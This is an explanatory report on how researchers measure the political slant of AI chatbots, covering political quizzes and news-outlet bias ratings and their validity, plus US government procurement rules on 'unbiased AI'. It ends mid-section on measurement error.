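# Media bias ratings and other yardsticks for AI political slant: are they valid?

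## What is being measured when an AI system is said to lean left or right?

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text in response to a user's request. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which many people now use to find out about politics. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and by January 2023 a German team had concluded that it leaned towards environmentalism and left-libertarian views, according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*. Many later studies of other models have also reported a lean to the left.

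In this research, slant means a systematic tilt of a text, news outlet or AI system towards one political side, relative to a stated neutral point. To measure a model's slant, a researcher has to compare its output with an outside standard, such as the answer key of a political quiz, the speeches of party politicians, or published ratings of the news outlets it cites. This standard is the reference, and people who treat it as correct often call it "ground truth". Most of the work uses American parties and outlets, so "left" and "right" usually mean the Democratic and Republican sides.

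### One word for several properties

In the simplest sense, slant is the position a model states. In April 2023 the Brookings researchers gave ChatGPT a series of assertions and told it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". It supported the claim that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and did not support the opposite claim. On other subjects its answers were inconsistent. ChatGPT replied "Not support" both to the statement that a universal basic income would be good policy and to the statement that it would be bad policy. Testing only one of these statements would have suggested a view that ChatGPT did not consistently express.

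Slant can also lie in what an answer includes or leaves out. When the same researchers asked whether Joe Biden was a good president and whether Donald Trump had been one, both answers began with a statement of neutrality, but only the answer about Biden went on to list notable accomplishments. Slant can appear separately in the tone towards politicians and parties, and in the choice of sources for chatbots that cite them. A model can also treat matching requests from the two sides unequally. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of asking a model to argue first that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it, to see whether one side gets full paragraphs and the other a few bullet points.

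OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, divides political bias into five categories. Three of them (opinions presented as the model's own, lopsided coverage, and refusals) overlap with the senses above. The other two are language that dismisses the user's viewpoint and language that amplifies it.

A chatbot can lean left on some of these properties and right on others. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage, and it says yes. Its answer gives four arguments against a rise and one for it, describes the Republican senator who opposes the bill as "careful" and the Democrat who wrote it as "strident", and links to two outlets that rating organisations place on the right. The user then asks for a speech for each side, and gets a full page in favour of the rise and three lines against. This chatbot leans left in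 its stated position and its handling of the two speeches, but right in its arguments, tone and sources. Five researchers who each scored a different one of these properties could therefore publish contradictory findings even if every score was correct.

For *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Brookings researchers tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in autumn 2025. One of them, Truth Search, belongs to Trump's social media company Truth Social. It cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and often on matters barely related to the question. But its answers came out liberal on both quizzes.

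### From concept to public claim

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted a framework from political science to the evaluation of AI systems. It begins with a broad idea that people understand in different ways. Researchers narrow that idea to an explicit definition, which states what they will observe and why. They then build an instrument, a procedure that turns observations into numbers, and apply it to get measurements. For political slant, the sequence is a concept, a reference, a score and then a public claim.

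The 2025 Brookings study shows each step from concept to public claim. It measured political leaning using two quizzes as references. The Political Compass Test is an online quiz of 62 statements that places the taker on an economic and a social axis, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center sorts Americans into types from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". To get a score, the researchers asked a chatbot each question three times, each time in a fresh chat, and entered the most frequent answer into the quiz. The study's public claim was that mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered at all.

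A measurement of political slant can go wrong at the concept, because people who use the same word may want different things. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, conceded there was "no agreed-upon definition of political bias" when it released its own test in November 2025. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to an instrument, so nobody can tell what the instrument was meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach argue in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) that many disputes over rival formulas for algorithmic fairness are really disputes about values. The same seems true of political bias. One person may want equal space for both parties while another wants answers that follow the evidence even where it embarrasses one party, and a better formula will not resolve that disagreement.

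A reference can fail because it was designed for another purpose. Political quizzes are designed for respondents with fairly stable opinions, and OpenAI objects that quiz questions rarely resemble what people ask chatbots. The score can also fail because it depends on the grader. Anthropic used two language models, Claude and GPT-5, to grade whether answers treated both sides alike. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, some of their grades differed, apparently because Claude's depended more on whether the answers were comparable in substance and presentation.

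Readers can also be misled at the last step, when a score becomes a headline. In the 2025 Brookings tests, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since an earlier round of testing, but it came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew quiz. A news story based on either result alone would have given a misleading picture of Grok, even though it reported the quiz result accurately.

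### The yardsticks

Researchers measure political slant against several kinds of reference. Outlet ratings are left-to-right scores or labels that rating organisations give to whole news outlets, and researchers can use them to score the sources a chatbot cites. Audience-based scores place an outlet by the politics of the people who read or share it. Source-level labels give each article the rating of the outlet that published it, without anyone reading the text. Political quizzes are given to the model as they would be to a person. Partisan-language similarity measures how closely a text's word use resembles that of one party's politicians rather than the other's. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes that models predicted with the votes that parliaments recorded. Panels of people can read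 and judge a model's answers, and a language model used as an AI judge can do the same far more cheaply. Paired-prompt tests, like the one about the Affordable Care Act, compare a model's answer to one side with its answer to the other, so the reference is equal treatment.

### How to test a yardstick

A measure of political slant should first be reliable, giving about the same result each time it is repeated. Arya, a chatbot that the conservative social network Gab built to hold right-wing views, gave differing answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings asked each one three times. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families on the Political Compass Test under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other settings. Most of the models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions,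 the language and the answer format all shifted the result considerably, so a single run gives only one of many possible results.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads 70 kilograms is perfectly reliable but doesn't measure weight. A model's quiz score could be just as steady without indicating anything about how the model handles a real request for help with a political essay. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and needs several kinds of evidence.

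Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same concept. In a typical check, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) scored Reddit comments by their resemblance to speeches in the 2021 Congressional Record, then compared the scores with seven other measures. All seven correlations were positive but modest. Even strong correlations would have been limited evidence of validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security, because two measures can share the same flaw.

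A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track concepts it should not measure. If a slant score moves left whenever a text is about climate change, whatever the text argues, the score is responding to the topic.

A known-groups test checks whether a measure gives the expected scores to cases whose politics are already known. Both quizzes pass with Arya, which they place firmly on the right (Pew's in the furthest-right category). But the test depends on choosing the cases well. Someone who assumed that Truth Search is conservative because a conservative company owns it would conclude from its scores that the quizzes had failed. Brookings offers a more likely explanation. Truth Search runs on Perplexity, an answer engine that draws on a wide range of websites, and Truth Social seems to have adjusted little beyond the sources it cites.

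### Three claims that need different evidence

Showing that model A is left of model B requires only that both take the same test under the same conditions, with enough repetitions for the gap to exceed the noise. Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass Test, and that ranking holds wherever one draws the centre. Anthropic's even-handedness scores, published in November 2025, do not support this kind of comparison. Fortune (2025) listed them as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A low score means that a model treated the two sides unequally, but it does not show which side did better, so Llama 4's 66% does not place it to the left or right of the other models.

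To show that a model's political slant has changed, a researcher needs results from the same test at two dates. Brookings therefore reused the exact prompts from a 2024 study by David Rozado, and found a clear shift only in Grok. The New York Times had already asked the May and July 2025 versions of Grok the same questions, and found that more than half of the answers had moved to the right. Other changes in a model can distort the comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the Brookings quiz questions, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, mostly refused or said it was choosing arbitrarily. Any difference between their quiz scores would partly reflect willingness to answer.

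The claim that a model is left of neutral is the only one of these that needs a zero point, the place on the scale that counts as neutral. Candidates include the middle of a quiz, the average voter, the midpoint between two parties, and equal treatment of matching requests. Moving the zero point can change whether each model counts as left or right of neutral without changing the models' order. Some claims rely on a zero point without stating it. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had 30% less bias than earlier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). This claim about change between models also depends on a zero point, because "less biased" means closer to neutral as OpenAI had defined it.

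Many studies report that language models lean left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) grants that many of these studies have poor methods, especially those that give models questionnaires, but argues that so many papers with the same finding must be detecting something real. The argument has some force because part of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as summarising news articles. But it is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because studies that use similar quizzes have similar midpoints, and more of them would not show that those midpoints match the political centre.

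### Why governments have begun to care

AI vendors in the United States have had money at stake in this question since July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

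The order contains no test, score or benchmark, and it tells the budget office to avoid over-prescription. Its wording is also hard to match to any yardstick. The only dogma it names belongs to the left, so it gives little help in deciding what counts as neutral. Its ban on intentional encoding depends on what developers meant to do, which no score of a model's output can establish.

The budget office's director issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, in the memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must request at least a usage policy, a technical summary of the model or system, user guides and a channel for complaints. They may also request the results of the vendor's own bias evaluations. The memorandum mentions paired political prompts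 as an example of such an evaluation, but it prescribes no measure or passing score. Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The memorandum lapses after two years unless the budget office decides otherwise.

Agencies have since put it into practice in different ways. The Department of Energy did so in May through *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told them that compliance was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

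The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, took a different approach. Its new contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, with formal rulemaking still to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared from the clause, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still run automated assessments for bias, "unsolicited ideological content", and any other factor it chooses. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases the bias of a model's output. Reporting such a change means claiming that the model has moved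 away from neutral, so contractors need a repeatable test and a neutral reference point to know when the duty applies.

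## How do rating organisations place a news outlet?

AllSides, Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias/Fact Check publish widely used ratings of news outlets, which offer a ready-made neutral point. The three organisations define the centre differently, so an outlet at zero on one scale may not be at zero on another.

### AllSides

AllSides gives each outlet a score from −6 (left) to +6 (right) and a label. Scores between −0.99 and +0.99 are Center, scores from 1 to 2.99 in either direction are Lean Left or Lean Right, and scores of 3 or more in either direction are Left or Right.

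Most of the evidence comes from blind surveys and editorial reviews. In a blind survey, members of the public read headlines and articles without branding, then rate the outlet as a whole. In an editorial review, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right examine the outlet's homepage, headlines, photos and articles, sometimes going back six months. They know which outlet they are judging. After a discussion, each reviewer picks a number, and the organisation takes a weighted average. In February AllSides (2026) introduced a quicker version, in which six reviewers work separately on a random sample of 15 headlines and seven full articles.

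AllSides has rated some outlets only by "independent review", which is the opinion of one reviewer and which it calls its lowest level of analysis. It publishes its confidence in each rating (low or initial, medium, or high). It also reviews some outlets far more often than others. AllSides' *Media Bias Verification Log* lists 11 blind surveys of CNN since 2013 but only one entry for Al Jazeera, an independent review from September 2019.

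AllSides says its ratings "reflect the average judgment of all Americans" and does not claim that they are correct in any deeper sense. Mastrine, Weinzierl and Gable (2023), in *February 2023 Blind Bias Survey Results*, wrote that bias is "in the eye of the beholder" and that no strictly accurate measurement of it exists. A Center rating is not a mark of quality. According to AllSides' *Media Bias*, a Center outlet may still omit important perspectives.

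### The Hill, from survey to rating

In December 2025, AllSides ran a blind survey that included The Hill, a news site that covers Congress and Washington politics (AllSides, *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW*, 2025). Staff collected ten items from each outlet: top headlines from two days, and its main stories about two big national events. They removed anything that would identify the outlet, and 438 people then rated The Hill's items.

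Sixty-seven respondents described themselves as on the left, 110 as leaning left, 102 as in the centre, 125 as leaning right and 34 as on the right. AllSides averages the ratings within each group and then across the groups, so that a large group cannot dominate. The 34 people on the right therefore had as much influence as the 125 who leaned right.

The Hill scored −1.15, which is Lean Left. Republicans and people on the right rated it Lean Left, while Democrats, independents and people from the left to the centre rated it Center on average.

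The Hill's published rating at the time was Center. AllSides' *The Hill* reports that in March 2026 a panel of six rated the outlet −1.03, which, like the earlier result, is Lean Left. Because this differed from the published rating, AllSides arranged a second review, and in April the panel gave it −0.66. AllSides averaged the three results to get a new published rating of −0.95, which kept The Hill in Center by a few hundredths of a point. The first two results alone average −1.09, which would have made it Lean Left.

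A small change in score can also change an outlet's label. AllSides' *AP’s Bias Shifts from Left to Lean Left, But Barely* (2026) reports that the Associated Press (AP) moved from −3.02 to −2.93 in May 2026, which changed its label from Left to Lean Left. A study of chatbot citations would record a change in every AP link if it used the labels, but a shift of only 0.09 if it used the scores.

The results for The Bulwark, a site founded by anti-Trump conservatives, raise more doubt about reliability. AllSides' *The Bulwark* gives −6.57 from a blind survey of 381 people in March and April 2026, and −1.60 from one of 576 people in May. The site is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, so the choice of articles or the mix of respondents probably caused much of the difference. AllSides' published score for the site, −3.91, is the simple average of those two surveys and an editorial review.

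The first of those survey results falls outside the −6 to +6 scale because surveys use a scale from −9 to +9. AllSides apparently averages the two kinds of score without converting them, which gives extreme survey results extra weight. This makes no difference near the centre, where the cut-offs are the same.

These ratings may not match the average judgement of Americans. In the February 2023 survey that Mastrine and colleagues describe, all 1,125 respondents came through AllSides' emails or website, so they already had some contact with the organisation. The survey opened with articles from three outlets whose ratings AllSides already trusted, one each from the left, centre and right, to give readers a sense of the range, so its earlier ratings helped to frame the new ones. Recruitment has since improved. AllSides' *Rating the Bias of Straight Arrow News, The Free Press, The Bulwark* (2026)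 reports that 293 of 643 respondents in May 2026 came through the polling company SurveyMonkey as a nationally representative sample.

Panels can also overrule public survey results. Blind readers gave the technology magazine WIRED −0.31 in December 2024, well inside Center, but AllSides published a rating of −4.07 after two editorial reviews, explaining that the reviewers had concentrated on WIRED's political coverage. Of the five outlets in the February 2023 survey, only Fox News and Axios ended up with the label the survey gave them. An AllSides rating often reflects the judgement of a small, politically balanced panel more than it reflects national opinion.

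### Ad Fontes Media

Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first Media Bias Chart in 2016 as a hobby. Her company, Ad Fontes Media, now has 40 active analysts who score individual articles and episodes. The company builds each outlet's rating from those scores. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, usually meet on Zoom. Each reads the article and scores it alone, considering the political positions it advocates, its language, and the topics it covers or omits. If the three scores are within eight points of each other, the company averages them. If not, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel. The analysts see articles as they appear online, with the outlet's name. Otero defended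 this to Poynter (2021), a journalism institute, saying "No one encounters content blind."

Ad Fontes sorts its analysts into left, centre and right mainly by how they see themselves and by their answers about 23 political topics. It also uses their colleagues' opinions of them, the Political Compass Test and Pew's typology quiz. Brookings gave the same two quizzes to chatbots, so a chatbot's quiz results and the Ad Fontes ratings of the outlets it cites are not entirely independent measures, even if they match.

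Ad Fontes Media's scale runs from −42 on the left to +42 on the right. Otero and colleagues describe nine categories of 12 points each, which would total 108 points rather than 84. In *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased*, the company calls scores within 6 points of zero "middle or balanced".

The positions of current American politicians set the main boundaries. Those of the median leaders of each major party mark the line between "strong" and "hyper-partisan", and those of the most extreme relevant elected officials mark the next line out. An article can land in the middle because it argues for a centrist position, balances opposing arguments (even far-left and far-right ones), reports facts with little comment, or has nothing to do with politics.

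An outlet needs at least 15 scored articles for a full rating. Over several weeks, staff choose the articles that the site displays most prominently. The company then uses a secret formula to give extra weight to articles with scores far from zero. Suppose an outlet has nine articles at 0 and one opinion piece at −20. The plain average is −2, but if the opinion piece counted three times, the average would be −5. Otero and colleagues say that *The New York Times* skews left and *The Wall Street Journal* skews right largely because of their opinion sections. Using these ratings would therefore overstate the slant of a chatbot that cites only the papers' news reports.

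Articles with very low reliability scores also get extra weight in an outlet's rating. This is a problem for discriminant validity, because a bias score should not change when only the accuracy of an outlet's articles changes.

The company adds new articles every day, most often for popular outlets, and is phasing out scores more than five years old. Since March 2025 it has also regularly rated foreign outlets on their domestic coverage, placing each on its own country's political spectrum. A German newspaper's score of zero is therefore relative to German politics, and a study that mixes countries cannot treat it as equivalent to an American newspaper's zero.

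### Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check, founded by Dave Van Zandt, rates outlets mainly on the positions they take. Contractors and volunteers may contribute research, but the primary editor has the final say on every rating. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, according to the organisation's *Methodology*, last updated in August 2026. They can also consult ownership records, funding disclosures and editorial policies, so they know whose work they are judging.

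They score the outlet from −10 to +10 in each of four areas, and a formula combines the scores:

- economic ideology (35%), from communism at −10 to radical laissez-faire capitalism at +10
- social values (35%), from strongly progressive to strongly traditional
- balance in straight news reporting (15%)
- bias in editorials and opinion pieces (15%)

The organisation labels an outlet Least Biased if its total is between −1.9 and +1.9. Totals from 2 to 4.9 on either side of zero are Left-Center or Right-Center, those from 5 to 7.9 are Left or Right, and those further out fall into the "extreme" categories. In the organisation's example, an outlet scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news and 0 on editorials, which gives a weighted total of −4.26 and a Left-Center rating.

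The weights make the score depend much more on ideology than on fairness in reporting. An outlet with perfectly balanced news and editorials but moderately left-wing positions on economics and social values (−5 on each) would score −3.5 and count as Left-Center. An outlet with centrist positions whose news stories promote only left-leaning perspectives would get −10 for news, but this would shift its total by just 1.5 points, so it could still count as Least Biased. Few real outlets would fit the second description.

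A separate guide from Media Bias/Fact Check, *Left vs. Right Bias*, lists typical left and right positions on subjects such as abortion, taxes, gun rights, immigration and voter ID. An outlet that favours almost all the positions on one side is rated left or right, while one that favours more than half of them gets a Center label with a lean. Media Bias/Fact Check describes the 2021 guide's perspective as American. It says its newer methodology uses a less strictly American spectrum but remains "primarily tailored" to the United States.

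Media Bias/Fact Check has applied the formula to new and repeat reviews since January 1, 2025. Outlets reviewed before then keep their old ratings until they are reviewed again, so two scores in the same download may come from different methods. Media Bias/Fact Check says its ratings are structured human assessments and does not claim they are scientifically conclusive.

### Ground News and scores based on audiences

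Ground News is an aggregator that groups reports of the same event and shows how many come from left, centre and right outlets. It takes its bias ratings from the three organisations above, according to CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025). For a story about Florida ending school vaccine mandates, Ground News counted 69 articles, 55% of them from centre outlets, 37% from the left and 5% from the right. These percentages are based on the ratings of the publishers, so they can be calculated without reading the articles.

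Combining ratings can reduce the effect of one organisation's odd result, but it cannot give the organisations a shared definition of the centre. If AllSides readers see no lean in an outlet and Media Bias/Fact Check finds that its editorials favour progressive policies, the average of the two ratings measures neither perception nor ideology. Ground News also derives its ratings entirely from those of three suppliers, so its agreement with any of them is not independent evidence.

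Audience-based scores don't involve anyone reading the content. Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, matched more than 1.5 million Twitter accounts with American voter records and counted who had shared links to each website between May 2011 and April 2022. They published scores for over 129,000 sites. The formula for a site is

score = (R − D) / (R + D)

where R is the proportion of Republicans in the panel who shared the site at least once, and D is the same proportion for Democrats. The scale runs from −1, for a site that only Democrats shared, to +1, for one that only Republicans shared. If 3% of Republicans and 2% of Democrats shared a site, it would score +0.2. Independents do not enter the calculation. CNN's score is −0.132, which means that Republicans were about 77% as likely as Democrats to have shared it.

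A score of zero here means that equal proportions of the two parties shared the site. That definition is precise, but it is still a choice. Yang and colleagues found that the average Democrat in the panel shared 74.9 different sites and the average Republican 54.5, and they acknowledge that the formula ignores this difference. A site that made up the same fraction of each party's sharing would score about −0.16. If that score were treated as the midpoint, CNN would be very slightly on the Republican side.

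Audience scores can also reflect where an outlet's readers live. That could explain much of the gap between news9.com, an Oklahoma City station's site that scores +0.297, and wickedlocal.com, a local news site in Massachusetts that scores −0.387. People also share articles to attack them, and a hostile quotation counts as a share in the data. The dataset's great strengths are its size and its fixed rule, which no editor can change for a particular outlet. But it ends in April 2022, and changes at Twitter (now X) make the work hard to repeat.

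### Five different zeros

| | Who judges | What they examine | Do they see the outlet's name? | Scale and centre band | What zero means | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | The public and politically balanced panels | About 10 items per survey; up to six months of content per full review | Surveys no, panels yes | −6 to +6; centre within 0.99 | Raters perceive no lean on average | Irregular |
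| Ad Fontes Media | One analyst each from left, centre and right | At least 15 prominent articles | Yes | −42 to +42; centre within 6 | Centrist, balanced, plainly factual or apolitical content, by current US standards | Daily, with popular outlets first |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | Researchers, with a primary editor deciding | At least 10 headlines and 5 stories, plus background research | Yes | −10 to +10; centre within 1.9 | Centrist ideology and balanced coverage | At each repeat review |
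| Ground News | The three organisations above | Their existing ratings | Mostly yes | Left, centre, right | A mixture of the three meanings above | Depends on the three |
| DomainDemo | No one; a formula | Links shared on Twitter, 2011–2022 | Does not apply | −1 to +1; no centre band | Equal proportions of Democrats and Republicans shared the site | None since April 2022 |

A score near zero can also hide strong political views. In May 2026, readers in a blind survey gave *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, an average of −0.02, almost exactly the centre. AllSides called this one of the most mixed results it had ever seen, because about 40% of respondents put the magazine on the left and 40% on the right. Opposing scores can also cancel out in Media Bias/Fact Check's formula, such as +7.5 on economics and −7.5 on social values. A chatbot that relied heavily on libertarian magazines could therefore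 look neutral on either scale.

How far the organisations' scores agree in practice is a separate question, because different definitions can still produce similar rankings.

### Are the raters themselves fair?

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative media watchdog, accused Ad Fontes Media of being "rigged to favor left-wing media". According to the MRC's main figures, which Ad Fontes repeats in its reply, 64% of left-leaning outlets had good reliability ratings, compared with 32% of right-leaning ones. About 2.9% of left-leaning outlets had low ratings, compared with 29% of right-leaning ones.

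Otero replied that the MRC had ignored the middle band and counted every outlet not exactly at zero as left or right. By her company's count, 1,623 of the reliable outlets were in that band, 204 were on the left and 19 were on the right. Among unreliable outlets, 58 were on the left and 211 on the right. Including the middle band corrects the MRC's categories but leaves a large gap between the sides. She also gives these numbers as percentages of all outlets, whereas the MRC compared rates within each side, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

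Otero's stronger point is that fair judges can produce unequal results. She compares the ratings with gymnastics, where a few countries win most of the medals. She suggests that the right may have fewer highly reliable outlets or may publish less on non-political subjects. She calls these explanations "initial musings", and bias among the analysts could produce the same figures. An independent check of the same outlets' accuracy would be a better test.

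Her other defence is that analysts from across the political spectrum reach similar scores, within the eight-point range 99% of the time. This is good evidence of consistency, but analysts can revise their scores after hearing from each other, so their final scores are not fully independent. They also all learn the same rules, so if those rules favoured one side, well-trained analysts from both parties would reproduce the error.

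Critics also object to the way Ad Fontes defines the centre. Its panels have equal numbers from the left and right and score articles against the positions of current politicians, so zero falls somewhere between today's two parties. If one party moved sharply, zero would move too, and an outlet's score could change even if its content had not. Otero and colleagues acknowledge complaints that their chart implies a "false balance". They answer that the scores describe content relative to current American politics, and that the midpoint is not necessarily the best or most valid position. This is a fair defence of the chart as a description of current politics, but it does not justify using the midpoint as a standard of neutrality for a chatbot, especially over several years.

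The Bulwark's ratings show how hard it is to tell whether an outlet's politics or the meaning of left and right has changed. In 2020 a single AllSides reviewer rated it Lean Right. In December 2025 a panel of six rated it Left, after an internal discussion about whether an anti-Trump outlet belongs on the left. AllSides says it does not automatically count anti-Trump content as left-wing, but that its panellists felt this outlet's criticism came from the left. The new rating could reflect a change in the site, a change in what Americans mean by left and right, or the switch from one reviewer to six.

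Outside assessments of the raters have been fairly favourable. In an article Poynter first published in December 2020, Tim Groeling, a communications professor at UCLA, and Kelly McBride, a journalism ethics specialist at Poynter, both praised the stated methods behind the AllSides and Ad Fontes charts. McBride warned that the charts could give people "a false level of faith" in outlets, and argued that accountability and the quality of reporting matter more than bias. Ad Fontes told Poynter that it reviewed as few as three articles per outlet, but its minimum is now 15.

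Otero also told Poynter that complaints from both left and right were a sign that her chart worked. Such complaints are weak evidence, since a bad chart could also annoy both sides. She wrote in a later article for Poynter that when people said the early chart was biased because she was, "they were right".

The organisations also rate each other. In its review *Ad Fontes Media*, Media Bias/Fact Check rates the company −1.0, or Least Biased, and says the company's chart broadly agrees with its own ratings. It admits it was reluctant to review a "friend or competitor", and a rating from an organisation with a similar view of the political spectrum is weak evidence that the view is right.

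### Do the raters use AI?

In August 2023, Ad Fontes announced a machine-learning model trained on more than 70,000 items that its analysts had scored. Otero and colleagues say the model now rates about 150,000 articles a day for commercial customers. The public Media Bias Chart still uses only human ratings, according to Ad Fontes Media's *Methodology*.

The model's bias and reliability scores each differ from the analysts' by about four points on average. The company considers this quite accurate, because the standard deviation between human analysts is about three points. Four points is a small error on an 84-point bias scale, but the centre band extends only six points either way, so the model could put many articles near its edge in the wrong band. The average also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model that regularly scored right-leaning articles four points too far right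 could have the same average error as one whose mistakes were random.

Media Bias/Fact Check says that it does not use AI to choose sources, weigh evidence or assign ratings, and that its staff may use tools such as ChatGPT only for light copyediting. AllSides contrasts its ratings with those of "biased AI" and lists no rating method that uses an AI model. CJR reported that Ground News uses AI to summarise the news but gets its bias ratings from the three organisations. A researcher who buys article scores from Ad Fontes to test a chatbot needs to ask which of them came from people, because using the rest would mean testing one AI system with another.

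## How much do the ratings disagree, and does it change results?

Organisations that define the centre differently can still rank news outlets in much the same order. Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, found a correlation of 0.8 between outlet scores from Ad Fontes Media and labels from AllSides (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none). This means one organisation's ratings account for about 64% of the variation in the other's (0.8 squared).

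That is close agreement about which outlets are further left than others. It is much weaker evidence about where the centre lies.

### How often the labels match

Raters' exact labels match less often than a correlation of 0.8 might suggest. In *Automatic large-scale political bias detection of news outlets*, Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025) found that Media Bias/Fact Check and AllSides gave the same label to 57% of 293 sites that both had rated.

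The researchers also compared Media Bias/Fact Check with an older set of audience scores, likewise based on registered voters' links on Twitter. After they sorted those scores into the same five classes, 46% of the labels matched. Most mismatches were between neighbouring labels, but some were larger. Of the sites classed as "least biased" by the audience scores, Media Bias/Fact Check had placed 32 on the left and 14 on the right.

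A match rate of 46% shows less agreement than it seems to, because so many outlets share one label. In Rönnback and colleagues' test data, a program that called every outlet "least biased" would have matched Media Bias/Fact Check 45% of the time. The audience scores still contain information about the other labels. On a measure of how well one set of labels separates the classes of another, where 50% is chance, the audience scores reached 69% and AllSides reached 74%.

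The choice of reference also changed how well a method appeared to work in the same study. Rönnback and colleagues trained programs to predict an outlet's lean from features of its coverage, such as tone and choice of topics. With the full set of features, the best program matched 72% of Media Bias/Fact Check's labels. Every program matched fewer than 60% of the audience-based labels.

### Same rating, different readers

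Yang, Xie and Wu (2023), in *The Shapes of the Fourth Estate During the Pandemic*, built another audience-based score from nearly a billion tweets about COVID-19 from March to November 2020. They estimated each user's politics from retweets, starting with politicians whose side they knew, and then scored each site by averaging the estimates for everyone who had shared it.

For American users, the results correlated at 0.94 with a 2014 Pew survey of news audiences, 0.75 with AllSides' labels, and 0.46, the lowest, with the ratings of paid online crowd workers. The closest match was with another measure of audiences, as one would expect if an outlet's readers and its content are related but different.

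Politico and CBS News were both rated centre-left, but Politico's audience was mostly on the left, while CBS News drew a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning users. Ratings and audience scores can also put outlets in opposite orders. CNN was rated left and NBC News centre-left, yet the people who shared NBC News were further left on average than those who shared CNN. Both measures can be correct. Researchers need audience scores to find out whose favourite outlets a chatbot cites, and content ratings to find out what kind of journalism it cites.

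### Agreement about reliability is a separate matter

Raters also agree to some extent about which outlets are trustworthy. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news quality and found correlations of 0.32 to 0.86 between pairs of sets. This is not evidence that raters agree about left and right, because two organisations could both trust Reuters and distrust a fake-news site while disagreeing about the politics of each.

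The study does show that a threshold designed for one set of ratings can give very different results on another, a problem that applies to political ratings too. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, has advised that a score below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 generally means a site fails to meet basic standards. When Lin and colleagues applied that threshold to other ratings, 80% of the sites scored by professional fact-checkers fell below it, but only 29% of those scored by Ad Fontes did. Part of the gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or published fake news. But a researcher who used the threshold without checking would still find very different amounts of "misinformation" with the two lists.

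### Why a high correlation is not enough

Correlation ignores the position of zero. If X and Y are two raters' scores for the same outlets and c is any fixed number, then

correlation(X + c, Y) = correlation(X, Y)

but

mean(X + c) = mean(X) + c

Suppose the outlets that a chatbot cites average −0.3 on one rater's scale, slightly left of centre, and a second rater scores every outlet exactly 0.5 higher. The two raters' scores correlate perfectly, but the chatbot's average on the second rater's scale is +0.2, slightly right of centre. The raters would agree on whether this chatbot's sources are further left than another's, but disagree on whether they are left of centre.

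Yang, Xie and Wu found that every outlet they profiled in the Australian part of their data had an audience whose average score was left of zero. This is probably because 71% of the Australian users in the sample leaned left, so even an outlet with a typical audience would get a left-leaning score. Yang, Xie and Wu advise comparing these averages with one another instead of treating them as absolute positions.

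### What random error does to a slope

Errors in a reference also affect studies that look for a trend. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot cites outlets less often the further right they are. The researcher plots each outlet's rating against its number of citations and fits a straight line. If each rating is the outlet's true position plus a random error, the line will on average come out too flat:

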